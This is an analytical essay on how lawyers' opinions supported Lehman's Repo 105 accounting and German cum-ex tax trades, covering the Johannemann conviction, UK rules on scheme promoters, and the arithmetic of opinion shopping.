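In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for $100 and recorded a sale. Repo 108 worked the same way, but with $108 of shares. The bankruptcy court's examiner found that the transactions were otherwise identical to ordinary repos (Valukas 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*). Lehman still received interest on the bonds, paid interest on the cash, and had to buy the bonds back. It could have raised the same money more cheaply through ordinary repos, with the same bonds and mostly the same lenders. Lehman offered the bigger haircut to get the accounting treatment, and the lenders didn't usually ask for it.

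Lehman's balance sheet shrank when it used the cash from a recorded sale to repay other debts. The sale itself only replaced bonds with cash. Valukas illustrates this with a simplified bank that has $27 billion of shareholders' equity. The bank's leverage is its total assets divided by that equity. Its net leverage is calculated the same way, after subtracting from total assets the $350 billion that arises from its secured lending to others.

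| Stage | Total assets | Leverage | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any transaction | $800 billion | 30 | 17 |
| $50 billion of ordinary repos, cash still in hand | $850 billion | 31 | 19 |
| Ordinary repos, cash used to repay debt | $800 billion | 30 | 17 |
| $50 billion of Repo 105, cash still in hand | $800 billion | 30 | 17 |
| Repo 105, cash used to repay debt | $750 billion | 28 | 15 |

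The bank in the last row owes as much as the bank in the third row, but it has left $50 billion of that debt, and the bonds that secure it, out of its accounts. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman would borrow money to buy the bonds back, and its balance sheet would grow again.

### Three quarter-ends

From 2001 until about the middle of 2007, Lehman generally kept between $20 billion and $25 billion in Repo 105. Then lenders and analysts began pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman could have sold assets, but many of its property holdings and loans had become hard to sell except at a large loss, and low sale prices would have cast doubt on its valuations of the assets it kept. A downgrade would also have been expensive, since by one internal estimate a one-notch cut in its credit rating would have required Lehman to post another $1.7 billion of collateral.

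It used more Repo 105 instead:

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 in use | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, noted in its working papers that a change of 0.1 in net leverage, or about $1.8 billion, was usually material. Repo 105 changed the ratio by 1.7 to 1.9, which is 17 to 19 times that threshold.

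Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 between November and May, and without Repo 105 it would still have fallen by 3.9. Repo 105 therefore accounted for little of the improvement over those six months, but it made Lehman look less indebted on each date than it was. Lehman could not easily stop using it, because stopping in February would have raised the published ratio from 16.1 to 17.3 just when Lehman was promising investors a reduction. Bart McDade called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" in an April 2008 email, two months before he became Lehman's president.

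Lehman's internal rules capped its use of Repo 105 at $25 billion and the quarter-end amount at 120 percent of the daily average. Lehman didn't follow these rules, and by 2008 it was using about twice the $25 billion cap. Ed Grieb, a former financial controller, told Valukas that such rules were there to make sure the transactions had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas thought their only plausible purpose was to avoid attracting attention.

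### Why the haircut and the legal opinion mattered

The accounting standard was FAS 140, the same one that Enron had used for its asset transfers. It set three conditions for treating a transfer as a sale:

- the assets had to be beyond the reach of the seller and its creditors, even in bankruptcy;
- the buyer had to be free to pledge or exchange them;
- the seller could not keep effective control of them.

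The 5 percent haircut was meant to satisfy the third condition. A promise to buy securities back would normally suggest that the seller still controls them. But the standard-setters reasoned that a seller can be sure of getting its securities back only if it holds enough cash to buy nearly all of them elsewhere in case the other side defaults. They wrote that cash worth 98 percent of the securities was typically enough. Lehman received $100 for every $105 of bonds, or about 95 percent, and concluded that this was too little to keep control.

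Lehman accepted worse terms so that it could say it had lost control of bonds it was bound by contract to buy back. Valukas did not decide whether this met the standard. He thought Lehman's failure to disclose the practice could make its accounts misleading either way.

Lehman needed the true-sale opinion to meet the first condition. Its July 2006 slides, *Accounting Theory Behind Repo 105 / 108*, show a tick under this condition and cite a legal opinion "obtained from Linklaters (for LBIE)" as the reason. LBIE was Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the group's London broker-dealer.

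### How American bonds reached London

Lehman told staff in its accounting policy that "we generally cannot obtain a true sale opinion under U.S. law," and that its London company typically carried out the transactions because such opinions were available under English law. Several former employees remembered that Lehman had been unable to get such an opinion from a firm in the United States. The Independent's *London link to $50bn Lehman cover-up* reports that Lehman went to Linklaters only after failing to find an American firm.

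American law on repos was not uniform. A federal court in New York had treated a repo as a sale in a dispute between its parties. But in 1994 the Supreme Court treated repos as secured loans in a tax case, partly because the supposed seller kept receiving the interest on the bonds. An American lawyer could therefore decline to give Lehman an opinion without thinking that Linklaters was wrong about English law.

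Choosing English law was not suspicious in itself. Lehman used a standard international contract governed by English law, the Global Master Repurchase Agreement, for these repos. LBIE was based in London, and if it failed, its creditors would make their claims there. An opinion under English law was the natural evidence to get for bonds that LBIE owned.

It is harder to defend the use of the letter for bonds owned by Lehman companies in the United States. Lehman moved them in these steps:

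1. The American company transferred $105 of bonds to LBIE in an internal repo with no haircut.
2. LBIE transferred the bonds to an outside lender for $100 in a Repo 105.
3. Lehman's parent company gave LBIE the missing $5, and LBIE paid $105 to the American company.
4. The American company used the cash, most likely to repay short-term debt. When the Repo 105 ended, the bonds came back the same way.

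American companies supplied a minority of the securities: $8.3 billion (21 percent) in November 2007, $14.9 billion (30 percent) in February 2008 and $13.6 billion (27 percent) in May.

If one of the American companies had gone bankrupt before its bonds were returned, its creditors might have argued that the first step was a loan, and an American court would probably have had to decide. That question was close to the one on which Lehman could not get an opinion. The second step may have been a valid sale under English law, but that does not settle whether the first was a sale or a loan.

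Lehman's managers do not seem to have examined this problem. John Feraca, who ran the desk that arranged repos, recalled that mid-level managers knew about the difference between English and American law but were indifferent to it. He could not remember anyone analysing whether the internal transfers complied with the firm's policy. Grieb knew that no American opinion was available and that American companies were sending bonds to London, but he told Valukas, "I never linked the issues in my head."

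In April 2008, staff in Asia asked whether Lehman's Australian company could use the same route and pass securities to LBIE for Repo 105. Marie Stewart, the global head of accounting policy, replied that she would not approve it "even if it technically works" and that she would explain after her holiday. A trader complained that this was unacceptable when the balance sheet was about to be so tight. Stewart's reasons may have had nothing to do with the law, but Lehman was clearly able to refuse this kind of transfer.

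### The letter of 31 May 2006

Lehman first obtained a Linklaters opinion in May 2001 and had the firm update it in 2004 and 2006. Valukas could find only the 2006 version, *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement*. In it, Linklaters considered whether a transfer under the standard contract was a sale or a charge, which is a form of security over property, like a mortgage. The lawyers had examined only the standard contract.

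Linklaters distinguished a sale from a charge by whether the original owner keeps an interest in the property. A seller intends to give up its whole interest, while a borrower who grants a charge keeps one and can demand the same property back when it repays the debt. Under the standard contract, Lehman was entitled only to equivalent bonds, meaning bonds of the same issue and amount, and the buyer could sell the originals in the meantime. Linklaters concluded that Lehman had sold the bonds and had a contractual right to buy equivalent ones.

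Linklaters then considered the features of the contract that might suggest a charge rather than a sale. For instance, the buyer had to pass on the interest from the bonds, which the US Supreme Court had counted as a sign of a loan. Linklaters thought this was consistent with a sale, because the buyer owed a sum equal to the interest and did not have to hold the interest itself for the seller. With shares, the seller could direct how the buyer voted only if the buyer still held them, so the seller could not make the buyer keep them.

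This reasoning depends on legal rights and gives little weight to the economic effect. Lehman gained or lost from changes in the bonds' value just as it would have in an ordinary repo. An English lawyer could acknowledge that and still call the transfer a sale, because the question was who owned the bonds.

Linklaters made several assumptions:

- no foreign law affected the opinion;
- the contract was valid and binding on both sides;
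- the seller was the beneficial owner of the securities when it transferred them;
- the securities were liquid, so the buyer could easily sell them and buy equivalents;
- the contract recorded the parties' real agreement, with no side agreement that contradicted it.

The first and third assumptions were less secure for bonds that came from the United States. If the internal transfer to LBIE was only a loan under American law, LBIE might not have been the beneficial owner. Linklaters also warned that the steps needed to transfer ownership depended on the law of the place where the securities were legally located. For a bond held through an account, that could be the country where the account was kept.

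Liquidity mattered because it affects what an English court will do if the buyer refuses to return the securities. For ordinary government bonds, the court will normally award the seller money to buy others. If the bonds are nearly impossible to replace, the court may order the buyer to return them, and then the seller probably still has an ownership interest in them. Lehman mostly used liquid securities, but its controls were intermittent. In October 2007 staff discovered that they had included positions that didn't qualify, and others had looked into using mortgages that summer.

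The last assumption was safer than at Enron, where Andrews & Kurth had to leave a planned early repayment out of the contracts. Lehman's obligation to buy the bonds back was in the contract, and Linklaters addressed it openly.

### Who was allowed to rely on it

Linklaters addressed the letter to LBIE "solely for your benefit in connection with the issue of the Notes". These repos did not involve an issue of notes, and the lawyers mentioned none elsewhere in the letter, so they had probably copied the phrase from a different letter. They barred LBIE from passing the letter to anyone else, and said that nobody else could rely on it or refer to it in a public document without Linklaters' consent. The one exception was that Lehman could give its auditors a copy "for the purpose of preparing the firm's balance sheets".

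Linklaters made an exception to let the auditors see the letter for the accounts, but accepted no responsibility to them for its contents. It gave no opinion on how to account for the repos and did not mention FAS 140 or any other American accounting rule. An auditor still had to decide whether an English sale by LBIE satisfied an American standard for the whole group, including the companies in New York.

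### What Linklaters could have known

Linklaters allowed the letter to be shown to auditors, so it knew someone would use it for a balance sheet. A lawyer who writes a true-sale opinion on repos for that purpose could easily guess that the client hopes to record them as sales. Linklaters also mentioned CUSIP numbers, which identify mainly American and Canadian securities, so it evidently had such securities in mind. But LBIE might have owned the securities itself, and nothing in the letter indicates that Linklaters knew of the transfers from New York.

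The letter does not mention the 5 percent haircut or the increases at quarter-ends. Valukas reported that outside lawyers had taken part in Lehman's original review of FAS 140, but Feraca could not name them, and Valukas found no evidence of whether Linklaters helped design the programme. The timing is also in the firm's favour, because in May 2006 Lehman had about $21 billion in Repo 105, less than half the amount it would reach two years later, and the pressure to reduce leverage had not begun.

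The technique may not have looked unusual in 2006. In the July slides, Lehman's staff marked Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns as users. By December 2007 they believed Lehman was the last big firm still using it, though Valukas did not check whether the others had ever used it.

Linklaters answered the criticism soon after the Valukas report came out. In a statement reported in City AM's *Linklaters put on alert over Lehman help*, the firm said that the examiner had never contacted it and did not suggest that its opinions were wrong or improper. It said it had reviewed the opinions and knew of nothing that would justify criticism. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* noted that nobody had suggested a conflict with UK law.

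All of this was fair, but Valukas did not interview the firm, so his report is little evidence of what its lawyers knew. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority said at the time that it was reading the report and would then decide whether to act. No public disciplinary case against the firm followed.

### Responsibility for an accurate opinion

Two law professors, Kershaw and Moorhead (2013), make the most developed argument for holding lawyers responsible in such a case in *Consequential responsibility for client wrongs*. They accept that the opinion was accurate as a matter of law, but call it a necessary precursor to the accounting treatment, which Valukas had described as balance sheet manipulation. The law already has principles for deciding when someone who helps another person do wrong shares the responsibility, and they argue that regulators could justifiably apply these to lawyers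 who work on transactions.

The professors' proposed threshold is a "real, substantial and foreseeable risk" of unlawful or probably unlawful action by the client, according to Legal Futures' *SRA needs to hold "overzealous lawyers" to account*. They wanted specific conduct rules because they thought the rewards of transactional work were too great to leave the matter to each lawyer's discretion. They admitted that without enforcement such rules would be no more effective than the existing broad principles, but thought that with clear rules lawyers would at least know what the profession expected of them.

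Bindman, an editor at Legal Futures, reported that lawyers from the City of London objected to the article at a seminar. They said that solicitors already had to uphold the rule of law and that regulators could enforce this duty in transactional work if they wanted to. They also said that lawyers stand up to clients in private, and that firms' pay structures do not reward aggressive advice in the way the professors supposed. They feared that a new rule would make lawyers too cautious to speak freely. Bindman was sceptical of the professors' proposal and wrote that they had not suggested any blame over the Lehman case. One of the professors replied below his piece that Bindman had "got our thesis wrong".

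Another objection at the seminar was that the client would go ahead even if the lawyer were stopped. That objection is weaker than usual here, because Lehman's own policy barred it from using Repo 105 without a true-sale opinion, and it had failed to get one in the United States. But it could perhaps have found another London firm, since a second competent lawyer would have had no reason to reach a different conclusion if the opinion was correct.

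On the public evidence, it is doubtful that Linklaters met the professors' threshold. The firm could have foreseen that Lehman would record sales, but FAS 140 may have allowed that. Lehman more clearly wronged investors in the notes to its accounts, where it wrote that it treated repos as financings and never mentioned the tens of billions of dollars of repos it had recorded as sales. *A Loophole In Financial Accounting* (Chang, Duke and Hsieh, 2011) also treats this description as a misrepresentation. Even Lehman's outside disclosure lawyers did not know about Repo 105, and a firm advising LBIE on English contract law would have found it harder still to predict what the disclosures would leave out.

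The case against Linklaters would be stronger if the firm had known about the American bonds or the surge in transactions before each quarter-end. It could easily have asked which companies' securities LBIE would be using and whose accounts the letter was meant to support. The answers might have led the firm to add a sentence excluding bonds borrowed from American affiliates. Even with that exclusion, Lehman could have used the letter for most of its Repo 105 transactions.

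### The claims against the auditor

Valukas found enough evidence to support claims for breach of duty against Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, and three successive chief financial officers. He also found enough to support a malpractice claim against Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, which had discussed the idea with Lehman before the programme began in 2001. One ground for that claim was that Ernst & Young had failed to tell the board's audit committee about Repo 105 or about the allegations of Matthew Lee, a Lehman executive who had raised the subject with the auditors in 2008.

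Ernst & Young maintained that Lehman's accounts followed American accounting principles. New York's attorney general sued the firm in December 2010, seeking the return of more than $150 million in fees. Ernst & Young agreed in 2013 to pay investors $99 million and settled the New York case in 2015 for $10 million. It did not admit wrongdoing in either settlement.

The auditor was easier to pursue than the law firm partly because it had addressed its reports to Lehman's shareholders, while Linklaters had written to a single company and disclaimed responsibility to everyone else. In April 2011 American standard-setters removed the test that had made the size of the haircut important, so a bank could no longer account for a repo as a sale by handing over more collateral.

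## Freshfields and the German dividend-tax trades: opinions that led to a lawyer's conviction

Ulf Johannemann, a tax lawyer at the international firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, wrote opinions between 2006 and 2009 for Maple Bank, a German bank that was claiming tax credits through share trades known as cum-ex. In January 2024 a Frankfurt court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for helping the bank evade tax. The court had much better evidence of what he knew than anyone had about Linklaters, whose knowledge of Lehman's trades was never established.

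### One tax payment and two credits

A German company that pays a dividend withholds tax from it. The shareholder gets a certificate for the tax, which he can use to reduce his tax bill or claim a refund. Cum-ex trades produced two certificates for one payment of tax. The name comes from the Latin for "with" and "without", because the parties traded a share with its dividend and delivered it without the dividend.

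The following example builds on one in *Vervielfachung des wirtschaftlichen Eigentums?*, a German law article, in which the withheld tax is €2.50:

1. The day before the dividend, a short seller (someone selling a share he does not yet own) sells a share to a buyer for €100, dividend included. He has two days to deliver it.
2. The company pays a €10 dividend. It sends €2.50 to the tax office and €7.50 to the share's actual owner, who gets a certificate for €2.50.
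3. The share is now worth €90. The short seller buys it from the owner at that price and delivers it to the buyer, with €7.50 in compensation for the missing dividend.
4. The buyer's bank issues a second certificate for €2.50, although nobody has withheld any tax from the compensation.

| | Before the tax claims | Tax claims | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner | −€2.50 | +€2.50 | €0 |
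| Short seller | +€2.50 | none | +€2.50 |
| Buyer | −€2.50 | +€2.50 | €0 |
| Tax office | +€2.50 | −€5.00 | −€2.50 |

The short seller ends up with the tax office's money, so the buyer needs a way to get a share of it. In the trades described in BGH (2021), a judgment of Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice, the parties divided the profit by using futures (contracts to trade the shares later at a fixed price) priced away from market levels. The original owners then took their shares back.

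The profit was often only cents per share, so the traders planned to trade millions of shares at a time. One fund with €34 million of capital borrowed enough to trade with €680 million. A trader kept a spreadsheet called "German Analysis" that listed who would sell short, who would buy, who would supply the shares and how they would split the proceeds.

### The argument that both credits were lawful

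The buyer needed a legal argument that he, as well as the original owner, could claim credit for the tax. Banks found one in a 1999 ruling by the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court. German tax law can treat an asset as belonging to its economic owner, someone with enough control over it to exclude even the legal owner. The court had held that someone who buys shares on the stock exchange can become their economic owner before delivery if, under normal exchange practice, nobody can still take the dividend away from him.

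Helmut Lotzgeselle, a presiding tax judge, told the German parliament that the banks' reading of this ruling was a major cause of the multiple credits. The banks reasoned that the buyer in a cum-ex trade owned the share once he signed the contract, so he could claim part of the tax the company had withheld.

In 2002 the banks' national association made this argument to the finance ministry, writing that multiple credits were the lawful result, according to Spengel (2021), in evidence to a Hamburg parliamentary inquiry. Spengel thinks the argument had no basis in either the statute or the 1999 ruling. But parliament did not respond until 2006, when it required the short seller's bank, from 2007, to withhold tax on the compensation payment. The duty covered only German institutions, so short sellers could avoid it by using foreign ones. Parliament also let the buyer's bank issue a certificate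 without checking whether the seller had owned the shares.

A lawyer who approved cum-ex in early 2006 could therefore point to a ruling from the highest tax court and to a ministry that had known about the argument for four years. Xinhua's *German lawyer sentenced to 3.5 years in prison for cum-ex tax fraud* (2024) notes that it was unclear for a long time whether such deals were illegal.

Germany's highest criminal court rejected the argument in July 2021, in a case about two traders and a Hamburg bank. The judges explained that the seller in the 1999 case had owned the shares and could give the buyer rights over them, whereas a short seller had only promised to find some. Two people also cannot both be the exclusive owner of one share, or the tax credits would multiply with every further short sale.

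The bank argued that it had effectively paid the tax because it had paid the full price for a share with a dividend (the €100 in the example). The court said the purchase price was a separate payment, which the seller's bank had to pass on in full, and nobody had withheld any of it for the tax office. The judges also classed the bank's claim as a false statement of fact, which made it tax evasion rather than an optimistic reading of the law.

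The Federal Fiscal Court reached the same result in February 2022 (Betriebs-Berater, 2022), in a case involving an American pension fund. Tax Journal described the ruling as the end of a decades-long discussion. Both rulings came more than ten years after Johannemann's last opinion for Maple.

### What Freshfields wrote and what Johannemann knew

London's investment banks usually went to Freshfields for cum-ex advice, and none of them would have traded without clearance from a leading law firm, according to *Top bank advisor admits turning 'blind eye' in tax scandal*, a Bloomberg report in Accounting Today. Freshfields' clients included JPMorgan, Barclays and Lehman Brothers.

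The clearest account of the Maple opinions is in BGH (2025), the decision on Johannemann's appeal. It sets the facts he assumed against those the Frankfurt court found:

| Opinion | Facts assumed in the opinion | Facts found by the court |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | The short sales and Maple's purchases were not coordinated, and the two sides did not share the income | The two sides agreed each day's total volumes and prices, and shared the profit |
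| March 2007, with the same facts in 2008 and 2009 | All prices were at market levels, including those of the options, and the two sides did not share the profit | Mispriced options divided the profit |
| Revised opinions for 2007 to 2009, after May 2009 | No mention of short sales | The trades depended on short sales |

The 2006 letter was partly true, because the traders carried out individual orders at different times and prices, but the judges called it incomplete and misleading. They said the 2007 letter was contrary to the truth.

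These assumptions made the legal argument much easier. A buyer who purchases shares on an open market may have no idea that the seller doesn't own them, and some defenders of cum-ex thought the buyer's ignorance should count in his favour. Maple could not claim ignorance if it had arranged the sales with the seller. If the two sides were splitting the withheld tax, they were plainly not trading shares as an investment.

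The revisions are even harder to explain innocently. In May 2009 the finance ministry began requiring a tax professional to certify that they knew of no short sales or prior arrangements behind such claims. Johannemann's new versions no longer mentioned short sales, although the trades they covered had not changed. In the Hamburg bank's case, a tax advisory firm supplied the certificate even though there had been both short sales and prior arrangements.

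The Frankfurt court found that Johannemann knew Maple was issuing itself certificates for tax nobody had withheld. He also knew that the profit consisted of this tax, that the parties divided it through mispriced derivatives, and that Maple would not tell the tax office. He thought it "very likely" that the office would refuse the credit if it understood the trades.

That last belief would not prove much by itself, because tax lawyers often expect the authorities to disagree with them, and sometimes the authorities are wrong. But a lawyer who expects to win such a dispute can describe the transaction accurately and argue about the law, whereas Johannemann left out the facts that would have started the dispute.

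### The confession and the sentence

Johannemann maintained for years that his advice was lawful. In December 2023, two weeks after the judges told him to expect a conviction, he confessed. "In reality, I didn't want to know the whole truth," he told them. He said he had aimed to make possible whatever clients wanted, by setting aside his own view of the law and not asking questions.

In his defence, he said that more experienced colleagues at Freshfields, where he became a partner only in 2007, had taught him to apply the law in a "mathematical" way that ignored common-sense objections. He said he had not really seen the problems at the time. His lawyer asked for a suspended sentence of under two years, according to International Tax Review's *Ex-Freshfields tax head receives three-and-a-half-year sentence for fraud role*.

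The account of his training is plausible and could explain why he found the ownership argument convincing, but it can't explain why he wrote that the parties were not sharing the profit. He also admitted only to avoiding the truth, while the court found that he knew most of it.

On January 30, 2024, the court convicted Johannemann of aiding tax evasion in four cases, one for each year from 2006 to 2009. Accounting Today's *Ex-Freshfields partner convicted over tax scandal* puts the tax loss at €374 million. Judge Werner Gröschel said that Johannemann had whitewashed the deals and broken basic principles of his profession. The judge compared the confession to a late goal in overtime and suspected that Johannemann was mainly angry about getting caught. Maple's former head of trading, who had cooperated fully with prosecutors, got a two-year suspended sentence and had to pay almost €2 million.

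Gröschel also said that any reasonably talented elementary school student could learn the principle Johannemann had violated: "You can't get twice what you only pay for once." That sums up well what was wrong with cum-ex, but the law looked less simple in 2006, when the banking association had been openly defending double credits for years.

The highest criminal court rejected Johannemann's appeal in July 2025, and Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Freshfields Lawyer Loses Appeal Against His Cum-Ex Conviction* (2025) reported that he must serve the full term. Freshfields was not a party to the trial, but it paid €50 million to Maple's insolvency administrator and €10 million to end the Frankfurt prosecutors' investigation of its work for the bank. The firm had long said it was confident that its advice was sound, but it later stopped making that claim.

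Other Maple bankers had already gone to prison, despite arguing that they would not have done the deals without the Freshfields opinions. Their argument supports the prosecutors' view, quoted by Above the Law (2024), that the advice gave the scheme a "supposedly legal appearance".

### Courtesy opinions and honest mistakes

German lawyers use the word *Gefälligkeitsgutachten*, or courtesy opinion, for an opinion written as a favour, in which the author supplies the conclusion the client wants. In the Johannemann decision, the BGH said that an incorrect opinion of this kind can amount to criminal assistance. But it was careful to protect ordinary legal advice, even advice that encourages a client who turns out to be committing a crime:

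- A lawyer may adopt a minority view on a disputed question, against the prevailing one, as long as it is legally tenable.
- A lawyer can give false advice by deliberately concealing that a serious opposing view or good counter-arguments exist.
- A lawyer can also give false advice by deliberately using false or incomplete facts to reach the desired conclusion.

The court upheld the conviction on the last of these grounds, so it did not need to decide whether a careful lawyer could have defended the ownership argument in 2006. If Johannemann had described the coordination and the mispriced options and still concluded that Maple could claim the credit, he would have had a much better defence. But the letter would have been far less useful to Maple, because any tax inspector who read it would have learned how the trades worked.

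The test is hard to apply without internal documents or a confession. KPMG and Jenkens & Gilchrist also wrote false statements of fact into their letters, but they could say that these were the client's representations. A prosecutor using the German test would have to prove that the lawyer knew the statements were false.

### Britain's measures against lawyers behind marketed schemes

Britain has a similar problem with barristers, the lawyers who argue cases in court and write opinions. Tax Policy Associates' *Rogue barristers are enabling a billion pound tax fraud* (2026), a report by a campaigning think tank, describes a company called Purity that employed about 700 agency workers. It paid most of them the minimum wage as salary and the rest of their earnings as a "loan" on which it deducted no tax. It kept £9 million in fees and went into liquidation owing £26 million in tax.

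Purity had advice from a King's Counsel, or senior barrister, which Tax Policy Associates had not seen. In the opinions it had seen on similar schemes, barristers assumed that the loans were real and did not mention the courts' modern approach to tax avoidance. These are the two faults that the German court described. The report argues that a promoter doesn't mind if such an opinion is wrong, because he wants it as protection against prosecution.

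Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, puts the plausible cost of these schemes at over £1 billion. The tax authority, HMRC, estimates that £0.2 billion of tax was lost to marketed avoidance in 2023–24, according to *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), its summary of responses to a public consultation. The two estimates may cover different things, because Tax Policy Associates regards many of these schemes as fraud.

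In March 2025 the UK government proposed two measures aimed at lawyers. The first would have overridden legal professional privilege, which keeps a client's legal advice confidential, when a promoter used an opinion to market a scheme. The second would let HMRC publish the names of lawyers who design schemes, even if all their work was privileged.

The Revenue Bar Association and the Bar Council, which represent barristers, objected to both in their *Response to HMRC consultation document published on 26 March 2025*. They complained mainly that HMRC had not distinguished people who honestly believe a scheme works from people who know it doesn't. The dishonest ones could already be prosecuted, and the two bodies said they would welcome naming them. But they called naming a lawyer for an honest mistake "draconian", and unfair if privilege prevented him from defending himself.

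They thought that overriding privilege would be unnecessary, because privilege does not cover documents created to further a fraud, even if the lawyer is unaware of the fraud. The Bar's regulator can also demand privileged papers. They also predicted that promoters would stop mentioning their opinions and barristers would start giving advice orally. Such advice might approve even more outlandish schemes, and nobody could inspect it later.

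This last objection is persuasive, because the cases against KPMG and Johannemann both depended on written documents. The barristers also proposed that prosecutors might more readily doubt a promoter's honesty if he had no recent, comprehensive and independent legal advice on the exact facts. That would rule out the worst letters, but it would also give promoters another reason to buy opinions.

In July 2025 the government dropped the override of privilege but kept the naming power. Under HMRC's policy paper *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (November 2025), a lawyer who cannot defend himself because of privilege may declare that he was not involved in promoting the scheme. A false declaration carries a penalty. This option helps a lawyer who knew little about the scheme or was not advising on tax, but it seems to offer little to one who designed a scheme and honestly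 believed in it.

In 2025, HMRC used its existing powers to name a practising barrister as a promoter for the first time. He told Legal Futures that any advice he gave a client was privileged, so he could not say more (*Practising barrister named a tax avoidance promoter in HMRC first*). The new Finance Act became law on March 18, 2026 (ICAEW, *The Finance Act*), and ministers made the regulations on lawyers' declarations on June 1 (UK Parliament, *Publication of Information About Tax Avoidance Schemes (Legally Privileged Communications Declarations) Regulations*, 2026).

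The Bill also contained a ban on promoting marketed schemes with "no realistic prospect" of success. *Written evidence submitted by the Chartered Institute of Taxation* explains that, as drafted, a promoter could face up to two years in prison even if he didn't know the scheme would fail, and would have no defence of reasonable excuse. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove what an adviser believed, but the institute feared the offence could also catch innocent errors in ordinary advice.

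The maximum civil penalty in the Bill was £1 million plus £5,000 for each participant. For a scheme like Purity's, with about 630 workers on loans, the maximum would be roughly £4.2 million, less than half of what Purity kept in fees. The institute supported the clauses on lawyers but doubted that the wider package would reach the 20 to 30 promoters still active. It understood that all of them had some presence offshore. HMRC expected the measures to have a negligible effect on tax revenue.

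## Why the opinions came out favourable: the cases compared

Johannemann went to prison for describing trades falsely, but Linklaters probably described English law correctly, so a single cause is unlikely to explain both cases. The table compares the five cases on the same six points.

| | KPMG (BLIPS) | Jenkens & Gilchrist | Enron's law firms | Linklaters for Lehman | Freshfields for Maple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
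| Who chose and paid the opinion-giver? | KPMG wrote one letter and picked the firm for the second; the client paid | The firm sold the shelter and wrote the letter; the client paid | Enron's officers chose; Enron paid | Lehman, after failing to get an American opinion | Maple Bank |
| Did pay depend on the answer? | Yes, a percentage of the tax loss | Yes, usually a percentage of the tax loss | Not directly, but refusing put future work at risk | No sign of it | No sign of it |
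| Main facts assumed | The client had studied the deal and expected a profit | The client had business reasons, and someone had analysed the profit | The contracts contained the whole deal | The London company owned the bonds | The buyer and the short seller did not share the profit |
| How wide was the question? | The whole tax result | The whole tax result | Sometimes narrower than the auditor needed | One standard contract under English law | Whether Maple could claim the tax credit |
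| Who objected? | Watson, Rosenthal and, at first, DeLap | Blanchard at Ernst & Young; a junior lawyer | Two lawyers asked about early repayment; Watkins complained later | American firms reportedly would not give such an opinion | Nobody known |
| What was wrong? | Wrong conclusion, based on false assumptions | Wrong conclusion, and some backdated trades | Some opinions incomplete; one allegedly lacked a necessary condition | Probably correct, but used for more than it covered | False facts, and a legal argument that courts later rejected |

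The top row hardly varies. In every case someone who wanted a favourable answer picked the opinion-giver, and at KPMG and Jenkens the opinion-giver was also the seller. But interested parties also choose and pay for nearly all sound letters. *The Limits of Lawyering* (Schwarcz 2005) describes the ordinary practice in deals with special purpose entities, where the company raising the money has its own outside law firm write the opinion for the investors' benefit. Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, thinks using an outside firm helps keep the opinion independent. Even if he is wrong, an arrangement common to good and bad letters can't by itself explain the bad ones.

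### Dependence on fees

Daugerdas had the strongest financial reason to write favourable opinions. He kept up to 70 percent of a fee that no client would have paid without an opinion. In *Sheltering Lawyers*, Rostain compares such percentage fees, which the accounting firms called "value-added", to sales commissions.

KPMG could have done without the $53 million from BLIPS. According to Rostain, tax services brought each of the big accounting firms between $800 million and $1 billion in 1998, so the BLIPS money was about 5 to 7 percent of one year's tax revenue. But revenue from tax services was growing by about 20 percent a year, and KPMG's partners had targets of their own to meet.

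Fees also can't explain why some people objected and others didn't. Watson and Rosenthal worked for the same firm as the partners who overruled them, and Watson wrote that he wanted to make money as much as anyone. The money seems to have affected how the firm handled the objections more than whether anyone raised them.

Enron's lawyers stood to lose a series of similar deals, and Schwarcz acknowledges that a firm that withheld this kind of opinion would risk being fired or not rehired. Fees are a much weaker explanation for the Lehman opinion. Linklaters wrote one letter and updated it twice in five years, and nothing public suggests that the firm depended on Lehman's business.

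### The arithmetic of opinion shopping

A client can also get a favourable opinion without influencing any adviser, by asking several and using only the answer he likes. Suppose each adviser independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a weak deal. If the client asks ten advisers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so he has about a 65 percent chance of at least one approval. If he asks fifty, that chance rises to 99.5 percent. In general, if each of n advisers independently approves with probability p, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

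None of these advisers needs to be corrupt. The one who says yes may have thought hard about the question and may not know that he was the tenth person asked.

The calculation assumes that the advisers' judgements are independent, which is unrealistic, since they read the same cases and went to the same law schools. If they always agreed with each other, asking fifty would be no better than asking one. More realistically, some weak deals are arguable and others are hopeless. Suppose one in five is arguable and each adviser has an even chance of approving it, while every adviser refuses the rest. A single adviser still approves 10 percent of weak deals, but the client's chance of getting an approval can't exceed 20 percent, however many advisers the client asks, because they all refuse the hopeless deals.

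It takes only a little eccentricity to change this. Suppose one deal in six is arguable, and each adviser independently has a 2 percent chance of approving a hopeless one. The average is again 10 percent:

| Advisers asked | Independent judgements | One deal in five arguable, the rest hopeless | One in six arguable, 2% chance of approval for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% | 24% |
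| 10 | 65% | 20% | 32% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 20% | 70% |

So if advisers mostly agree, a client gains little by asking only a few of them, but a client who asks fifty can usually find one who disagrees.

Lehman is the best example of opinion shopping among the five cases. There was little point in asking more American firms, since they were applying the same law and would tend to give the same answer. Lehman got its favourable opinion by taking the question to another legal system, where that answer was probably right, rather than by finding an eccentric lawyer.

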